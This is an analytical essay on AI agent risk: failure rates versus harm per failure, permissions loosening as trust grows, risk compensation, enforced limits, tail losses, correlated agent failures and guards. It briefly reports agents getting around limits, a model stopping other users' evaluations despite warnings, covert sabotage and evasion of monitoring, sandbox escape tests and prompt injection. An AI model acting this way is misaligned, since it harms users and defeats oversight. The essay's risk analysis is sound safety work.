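Capability can also reduce the damage, since a better agent may notice its own mistake and report it. In the Princeton airline tests, where all models had the same tools, a 2026 model's violations were slightly less severe on average than a 2024 model's. But the newer model had few violations to average, and the airline tools are fairly narrow, so we can't infer much from this result about agents that can run code.

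### Limits that have to keep up with the model

A model that is capable enough may also get around a limit, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did, and the limit then no longer caps the harm from a failure.

Some limits need more upkeep than others. Nagaraj and Lee model an arms race in which attackers and defenders both use AI agents and both become more capable. In the model, removing a dangerous ability from a system protects against that ability at every later capability level. If a measure only weakens attacks, defenders have to keep rebuilding it as fast as attackers improve. Detection is the least durable, because defenders have to re-establish it against attackers' full capability, however much the defenders have already invested in it.

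These results come from a mathematical model with illustrative numbers, and they concern attackers rather than an agent's own mistakes. But the distinction also applies to the refund agent. If its software has no command for deleting customer records, switching to a better AI model doesn't add one. A monitor for suspicious deletions, however, has to recognise whatever the new model does, so it may be less successful than it was with the old one.

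Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) treats the effectiveness of its safeguards as dependent on the model's capability. It considers whether Mythos Preview might take harmful actions inside an organisation that relies on it, such as tampering with safety research. It estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt such an action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. These estimates resemble the failure rate and the chance that a failure causes harm. For the second estimate, Anthropic used tests of how well the model can act covertly.

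Anthropic also concluded that it couldn't rely only on restricting what Mythos Preview could do. The model wasn't allowed to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions that worried the company. An agent that does broad technical work needs broad permissions, so the most capable agents often can't be given the narrow limits that best keep harm given a failure independent of capability.

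### How permissions change with trust

People decide whether the limits stay the same, and a company has good reason to give a more reliable agent more to do. Suppose the refund agent's failure rate falls from 4% to 1%, and the shop responds by raising the refund limit from $100 to $1,000. If each failure costs the full amount, the expected loss per task rises from $4 to $10, even though the agent fails less often.

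Claude Code users let it run without manual approval about twice as often after 750 sessions as when they were new to it. Anthropic cautions that the product asks for approval by default, so some of this change may come from people adjusting the settings to match preferences they already had. The comparison also shows how oversight changes with the user's experience, not with the model's capability.

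Anthropic's data on its own staff are more relevant. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a better model may need less help, so fewer interventions don't prove that people were watching less closely.

Other data suggest that capability is only part of the explanation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic would have expected a jump with each release if better models were the only cause, so it also credits growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

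Some users have since removed most of the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules allowed any command or were broad enough to have much the same effect. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

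Users may remove permission checks more out of fatigue than out of trust in the agent. They approved 97% of the requests they saw, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They could use a sandbox instead, but they would have to configure it for each new capability. Tired users might remove the checks even if the agent weren't getting any better. Whether the reason is trust or fatigue, the new model has looser limits than the old one.

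Human reviewers can become less careful even if nobody changes a setting. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, but about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A more reliable agent will produce longer runs of harmless requests, so its reviewers may be less alert when a dangerous one appears. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic was also using the result to argue for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

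### A better-aligned model with more risk

The Mythos Preview system card describes the two dimensions moving in opposite directions. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the "best-aligned model" it had released, by a significant margin, but also thought the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. Similarly, people give a more capable model wider permissions and watch it less closely. Its methods may also be harder for an ordinary user to follow.

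One incident shows how broader access adds to the harm a failure causes. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. A model with access only to that researcher's jobs could have made the same mistake without affecting anyone else.

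Anthropic reports that tests of the model's decision-making alone showed a lower risk than for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall risk as very low but higher than its predecessor's, and attributed the increase to the model's capabilities and the new uses they allow. This is a judgment, since Anthropic didn't measure the average damage from each model's failures. Still, Anthropic clearly expected better avoidance to come with greater harm per failure. It also urged outside users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

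### Whether safer cars make drivers reckless

Economists have studied a similar possibility in driving since 1975, when Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. This is called risk compensation. Peltzman evaluated the US car safety standards of the late 1960s and concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset the standards' benefits. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on risk compensation in HIV prevention, states that these results have since been proven wrong.

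Seat-belt laws are a good test of risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they are better protected. Belts protect the people in a car but not pedestrians or cyclists, so if belted drivers take more risks, more people outside cars should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared American states as they introduced these laws and found no significant support for risk compensation.

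*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data. It associated primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. Deaths among people outside vehicles didn't clearly change. But in three of the four versions of the analysis that gave more weight to states with larger populations, changing from a weaker law to a primary one was associated with more deaths outside vehicles, which points to compensation.

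*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) provides more support for compensation, using national records covering 2.6 million cars in Israel. Car models with systems that warn drivers about leaving the lane, following too closely or approaching a pedestrian had roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, after adjusting for the number of cars, the distance driven and the type of car. But when Vertlib and colleagues used parking tickets to identify drivers who tend to break rules, the effect appeared only in that group. They compared car models, not individual drivers before and after getting a warning system, so differences between buyers may explain some of the result.

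The two kinds of equipment correspond to different risks with AI. Seat belts limit the harm from a crash, but the worry is that they make crashes more frequent. Similarly, Huang and Zhou observe that the coding agent Codex CLI can offer a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox limits the damage. More mistakes may go through when no one checks each step. Warning systems are meant to prevent crashes, but the worry is that drivers respond by speeding, which also makes a crash more severe. This resembles a shop that raises the refund limit because its AI agent makes fewer mistakes.

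The driving evidence suggests that compensation is possible but not inevitable, and that it needn't cancel the benefit. But this evidence may understate the problem for AI. Drivers can go only somewhat faster, and they risk their own lives when they do. A company can raise an agent's refund limit a hundredfold by changing one setting, and customers may bear much of the loss.

### The argument from a doomed climber

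Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take the worry much further, arguing that safety measures could make AI more dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her only makes her fall from a greater height.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

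- **Certain failure:** a safety failure will occur.
- **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- **Comparison:** with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
- **Common decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the argument doesn't cover small errors such as mistaken refunds. They also exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

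If failure is certain, avoidance can only postpone it, and how bad the outcome is depends on the harm given a failure. That harm grows the longer failure is postponed, because AI becomes more powerful in the meantime. The two dimensions are then linked even if nobody deliberately loosens a limit.

Cappelen and colleagues use "optimism" for the reply that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, unlike causing damage. Even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, a brief lapse is enough to cause a disaster.

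Another reply, holism, is that we should care about total harm, not just the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues respond that their reasoning, if right about one climb, is right about every climb. But this doesn't follow. Suppose a failure in year t does t units of damage, and AI development continues afterwards. The chance of a failure each year is 50% without safety measures and 10% with them.

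The first failure comes in year 2 on average without the measures and in year 10 with them, so the measures make it five times as bad. But the expected total damage over the first ten years is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27.5 units without the measures and 5.5 with them. The argument therefore holds only if the first failure matters much more than the later ones. This could be true if a small early disaster would persuade people to stop, or if nobody would survive a late one.

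The reply that most directly concerns harm given a failure is mitigation. It accepts that the climber will fall, but denies that a higher fall has to be worse, because a net can be put under her. Cappelen and colleagues object that damage is harder to undo than to prevent, just as a ripple in a pond is harder to remove than to make. They add that mitigation may delay failures or spread out their timing. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while one equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does an average of (1 + 81) / 2 = 41 units, even though the average date is the same.

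The ripple comparison applies to repairs, such as restoring a backup, but not to limits set beforehand. A refund cap blocks refunds before they are made, so there is nothing to undo. The refund example doesn't show whether any limit would hold against an AI powerful enough to kill 10,000 people, which is a harder question.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both make failure less likely and reduce the harm if it happens. Handles fixed to the rock make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does, so climbing higher with handles could be safer overall. Limiting an agent's access could also be safer overall if the limit reduces the damage by more than the added trust increases it.

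### Rating agents at fixed permissions

Evaluators can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of wider permissions by changing one at a time. For example, a shop could test its old and new refund agents under each of two refund limits and record the average damage per failure.

| | $100 limit | $1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $60 | $300 |
| New model | $75 | $600 |

If the shop upgrades the model and raises the limit together, the average damage rises from $60 to $600. The new model would have added only $15 under the old limit, so most of the increase comes from raising the limit. Under the $1,000 limit, the same upgrade adds $300. A tight limit therefore reduces the damage and also makes the rating depend less on the model.

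The IIHS crash-tests fast and slow cars at the same speed, even if their owners will drive them differently. Similarly, rating two AI systems at the same fixed permissions lets a buyer compare them without the result depending on how much operators trust each one.

The rating can mislead if nobody uses the system with the permissions it was tested under. A developer could test an agent with a $100 limit and sell it to companies that set the limit at $10,000. Evaluators should also report the harm under the permissions that customers grant, and measure it again when those permissions change.

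They should also name the most capable model they have tested each limit against. For example, outside testers told Anthropic that an early version of Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date security patches. That is useful evidence about models of similar or lower capability, but not about the next generation. Even this model might have done better with a larger computing budget, because its performance was still improving when the testers' budget ran out. A report on a limit should therefore give the model, the budget and the date.

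When a new model arrives, evaluators have to decide which tests to repeat. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence come with a statement of how strongly it depends on the model and other components. The required response then depends on the size of the change:

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
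| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A refund cap that the server enforces might have only a peripheral dependence on the model, so after a major upgrade a person would only have to confirm that the evidence still applies. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have a critical dependence, so the company would have to test the monitor again from the start. These settings are illustrative defaults, and the register doesn't account for many small changes adding up to a large one.

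Under another of Srivastava's rules, evidence that is due for a retest can't support wider authority. The shop couldn't install a new model and raise its refund limit based on tests with the old one. Trust can still grow, but the shop has to check the limit before acting on that trust.

### When independence holds

The ceiling on harm is independent of capability under three conditions:

- Software outside the model enforces the limit, and the model can't change the values that the software checks.
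- The limit has held in tests against models at least as capable as the one in use.
- Nobody loosens the limit when the model changes.

For average harm to be independent of capability too, either the permission must be so narrow that a model's skill adds little to the damage, or failures must reach the ceiling on harm whichever model causes them. Evaluators must also compare the same mix of failures across models, since a new model may make different mistakes.

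A $100 refund limit can meet all of these conditions, but a coding agent's permission to run any command on a company's network probably can't, because the damage depends heavily on the agent's skill and the company can't easily determine the maximum. For an agent with that permission, last year's measurement of harm given a failure is a poor guide to the harm a failure by this year's model would cause.

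## When prevention and damage limitation can replace each other

Prevention and damage limitation can replace each other if only the average loss matters. Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the average harm per failure, so halving either one halves the total. A company that has to give its agent broad permissions may therefore be able to compensate by using a model that fails less often, and a company whose model fails often may be able to compensate with tight limits. Suppose the refund agent fails in 4% of tasks and each failure costs the full refund limit of $100. The expected loss is $4 per task. Either halving the failure rate or lowering the limit to $50 would reduce it to $2.

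The shop can choose whichever is cheaper, prevention or damage limitation, but improving one makes the other less valuable. Lowering the limit from $100 to $50 saves an average of $2 per task at a 4% failure rate, but only 50 cents at 1%. On this reasoning, a shop with a model that rarely fails has little reason to set tight limits.

### Why the average isn't enough

Average loss is not enough to compare prevention with damage limitation when a rare failure can be very expensive. A 10% chance of losing $10 and a 0.001% chance of losing $100,000 both average $1 per task. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent with the first risk will almost certainly lose between $700 and $1,300. An agent with the second has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 or more. A shop with $20,000 in the bank can absorb the small losses, but a $100,000 loss would bankrupt it.

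*Expected shortfall* measures this difference. It is the average loss across the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of tasks. The agent with frequent small losses has an expected shortfall of $10, because it loses $10 on every task in its worst 1%. The other agent loses $100,000 on one in a thousand of the tasks in its worst 1% and nothing on the rest, so its expected shortfall is $100.

Another common measure, value at risk, is the loss that only the worst 1% of tasks exceed. It is zero for the agent that could bankrupt the shop. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, extra review and reversal brought an agent's value at risk below the company's limit of $2,500, but the agent's expected shortfall levelled off above that limit.

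Srivastava also asks companies to record a *stressed loss*, the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. Companies can do this without estimating the scenario's probability, which helps because they rarely have enough data to do so for a one-in-100,000 event. The shop only has to ask whether it could survive losing $100,000.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, no amount of detection or reversal can replace prevention. Their example is a customer-service agent that can send money outside the company, where some transfers can't be recovered. The company can review the agent's actions and block bad ones, reverse or reduce the damage, or make some actions impossible, which Nagaraj and Lee call prevention. It wants to keep the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions below $2,500.

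Suppose the company uses no prevention. At best, review and reversal eliminate every recoverable loss, which leaves the irreversible transfers. Under the worst attack in the example, these happen in about 0.594% of sessions, so they make up about 59% of the worst 1%. Each loses at least $50,000. The average loss in the worst 1% is therefore at least

$50,000 × 0.594% / 1% ≈ $29,700

This is nearly 12 times the company's limit, however much it spends on review and reversal. The simulated figure was higher, at about $148,000, because most of the transfers were larger than $50,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a company could do the same calculation for its own agent before building it.

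Nagaraj and Lee also calculated the cheapest mix of controls that would meet the company's limits. That mix prevented about 99% of the irreversible transfers, even though prevention was the most expensive control per unit. It also used much review and reversal to deal with the recoverable losses.

### How much the assumption supplies

This conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. Reversal can't undo such an action by definition, so if review can't stop it either, prevention is the only one of the three controls left. The proof adds a way to calculate whether the remaining loss is too large.

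The assumption is often false. For example, an employee who has to approve each transfer sees it before the money leaves. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check, including irreversible ones. Nagaraj and Lee accept that if review stops such an action with probability q, the minimum loss shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size. They describe their result as a claim about how a particular system is built, "not a universal law".

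With those numbers, review would have to stop at least 98.3% of the irreversible transfers to bring $148,000 below $2,500, which is a demanding standard. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and its automated check blocked 89%. Transfers differ from commands, and a reviewer who sees only a few large payments a day might do much better. But in the simulation, an irreversible transfer got past the reviewers in about 0.066% of sessions, or 660 times a year for a company with a million sessions a year. Prevention may therefore be hard to replace in practice, although the proof doesn't establish that replacing it is impossible.

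Better judgment by the model, though not one of the three controls, could also replace prevention. The same calculation gives an acceptable loss if the agent attempts irreversible transfers in only 0.01% of sessions. Showing that the rate is this low is difficult, because it would take about 30,000 test sessions without a single attempt, and the result would hold only for the kinds of attack in the test.

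### Why removing a permission counts as prevention

If the failure is the agent's attempt to make a bad transfer, most of what Nagaraj and Lee call "prevention" limits the harm from that failure rather than avoiding it.

| Measure | Effect when the failure is the attempt | Nagaraj and Lee's category |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model not to attempt the transfer | Fewer failures | None of the three controls |
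| Removing the permission to make transfers | Less harm per failure | Prevention |
| Delaying the moment a transfer becomes final | Less harm per failure | Prevention |
| Recovering the money afterwards | Less harm per failure | Reversal |

The theorem therefore supports limits that software enforces outside the model. It doesn't show that a company needs a careful model. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a trading desk caps the size of orders at the gateway to the exchange, because nobody can undo a trade once it has gone through. The cap blocks larger orders even if the agent is as reckless as before.

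The delay in the table also shows how much depends on the definition. In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee model an irreversible action that takes no time at all. If an agent takes such actions at a constant rate Λ, the probability of at least one during a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula because nobody has time to intervene. But if a transfer takes an hour to become final, a monitor that reacts within the hour can stop it. Nagaraj and Lee classify the delay as prevention, although it saves money only if someone then detects the bad transfer, so this case requires both prevention and detection.

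### Agents that fail together

An insurer could make the rare $100,000 loss bearable by covering thousands of shops, as long as the shops' agents failed independently. Agents that share a model may fail together.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a refund agent that has a 0.5% chance per day of a fault that costs $500. If the faults are independent, about five shops make a claim each day and the insurer pays about $2,500. If every agent runs on the same model and the fault affects all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing on 199 days out of 200 and $500,000 on the other. The daily average is $2,500 either way, but the average payout on the worst 1% of days rises from about $6,000 to $250,000.

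Nagaraj and Lee prove that this extra risk doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. In their simulation, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses at the 99% level. With 256 agents, the reserve fell to $153 per agent if they were independent, but only to $782 if they shared a model.

Preventing the fault and limiting its damage affect the insurer differently. If the fault becomes ten times rarer, the insurer's bad day comes once in 2,000 days but still costs $500,000. If the shops cut each loss from $500 to $50, the bad day comes as often as before but costs $50,000. Using several different models would also reduce the loss on a bad day, even if each agent's failure rate and harm per failure stayed the same. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal the risk of many agents failing together.

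Agents can also pass a failure on, for example through shared passwords or persuasive messages. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. If the average, β, is above 1, a large outbreak can reach a share S of a big fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

Suppose shared passwords contribute 0.8 to this average and messages contribute 0.4. A company that checked either route alone would expect outbreaks to die out. Together the two routes give 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches about 31% of the agents. Dividing the fleet into ten groups with no contact between them would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 3% of all agents. The calculation assumes that an agent compromised by either route can spread the problem by both.

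Using different models may not be enough, because Nagaraj and Lee show that agents built on different models can still fail together if they copy one another more when conditions are bad. They call it a conjecture that real agents do this.

Safeguards can fail together as well. If five monitors all read the same activity log, an attacker who falsifies the log deceives all five. When the errors of N monitors have a correlation of r, the average of their readings has r + (1 − r)/N times the error variance of a single monitor. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors leaves 60% of the variance, and adding more monitors can't reduce it below 50%.

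### Why a careful model still needs limits

The opposite argument is that even a very good model needs limits on the damage it can do, because nobody can show that it will never fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make this argument in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, drawing on their experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control.

A critical aircraft system may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. Engineers rely instead on understanding how the software works. Nobody understands a large AI model in that detail, so evaluators have to test it from the outside. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such methods, including random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), give "very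 low confidence".

Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a *guard*, a simpler component that checks the main system's behaviour while it runs. A guard is useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Working out the right refund means reading the customer's email and the policy, but checking that the refund is below $100 takes one comparison. They also want designers to plan how a system will reach a safe state after an error and how people will recover if it doesn't.

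The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view of planted instructions. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to treat these attacks as a permanent risk and, if an agent acts on a model's output, to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. SQL injection, an older attack that slips database commands into ordinary input, has a reliable fix, but for prompt injection the agency hopes at best for "reducing the likelihood or impact of attacks", as The Record reports. The agency suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

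But a system with guards still needs good judgment, because a guard enforces only the rules someone thought to write. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements, and that the accidents came from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, a refund cap won't stop an agent from threatening a customer with a lawsuit. A model with good judgment might not make that threat, even if nobody had written a rule against it.

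### One score, two numbers or separate minimums

A single score makes agents easy to rank, but a good result in one area can hide a bad one in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calculates a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average, which covers consistency, predictability and robustness. They call safety violations "a tail phenomenon", because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. If they averaged all four scores equally, a 0.04 rise in consistency would cancel out a drop in safety from 1.00 to 0.96.

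Rabanser and colleagues' safety score has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it multiplies the rate of violations by their severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs with a severity of 0.25 scores 0.975, and so does one that breaks a rule in 2.5% of runs with the maximum severity of 1. They also publish the rate and severity separately, so readers can tell these agents apart.

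Reporting an agent's failure rate and its average harm per failure can still hide a rare disaster. If 99 failures cost $1 each and one costs $100,000, the average loss is about $1,001, which is far from the loss in any of the 100 cases. Evaluators should therefore report the largest plausible loss as well as the average.

A company can also set a separate minimum standard for each dimension. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. Suppose the shop accepts only agents that fail on at most 5% of tasks and lose at most $1,000 per failure.

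| Agent | Failure rate | Loss per failure | Expected loss per task | Meets both standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $10 | $1 | No |
| B | 0.001% | $100,000 | $1 | No |
| C | 2% | $100 | $2 | Yes |

The shop ends up with the agent that has the highest expected loss. Rejecting Agent B makes sense because its one large failure would put the shop out of business. Rejecting Agent A is harder to justify because its mistakes are cheap and the shop can budget for them. The shop would need a separate reason to limit the failure rate, such as customers leaving if it gets one refund in ten wrong. A sensible compromise is to use the minimums to exclude unacceptable agents and then compare the expected harm of the rest.

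Srivastava's R-BED method separates evidence about technical failures, deployment controls and consequences, and doesn't combine them into one score. Strong evidence of one kind can't make up for missing evidence of another. A thousand correct refunds don't show whether the shop's server would reject a $4,000 refund, because the agent never requested one. Since this rule applies to evidence rather than risk, a strong limit can still compensate for a weak model, but the shop has to test the limit before relying on it.

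Even then, R-BED allows only a partial trade. Once the server check has stopped all 60 forced attempts in Srivastava's refund example, the company can run only a pilot on 5% of its tickets for 30 days. R-BED requires a tested control outside the model that stops the failure, as well as the 5% cap, because the cap only reduces how many customers a failure could affect. The company can't deploy fully yet because it has no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never go through.

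### What guidance and company frameworks ask for

The NCSC's advice covers both how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it can do. According to Srivastava, two broader frameworks, NIST's risk management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, set out what an organisation should achieve but not how to get from a test result to a decision to deploy. If so, a company that follows them still has to decide for itself how rare failures must be and how much damage is acceptable.

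Nagaraj and Lee use US banking regulators' 2011 guidance on managing model risk as a template for AI agents. But Srivastava points out that the regulators' revised guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a bank's refund agent.

In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national frameworks for AI safety and found no mention of guards or of *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection. The frameworks relied on tests such as red-teaming and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". In car-safety terms, the frameworks dealt mainly with crash avoidance. One exception was a research proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, in which a separate verifier checks a system against a formal safety specification.

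Since then, OpenAI has added its internet restrictions and 35-second halt, and Anthropic has separately estimated how likely Claude Mythos Preview is to attempt harm and how likely such attempts are to succeed. But a customer can't tell from Anthropic's overall rating of "very low" risk how much of the safety depends on the model's good behaviour and how much on Anthropic's own safeguards, which the customer may not have.
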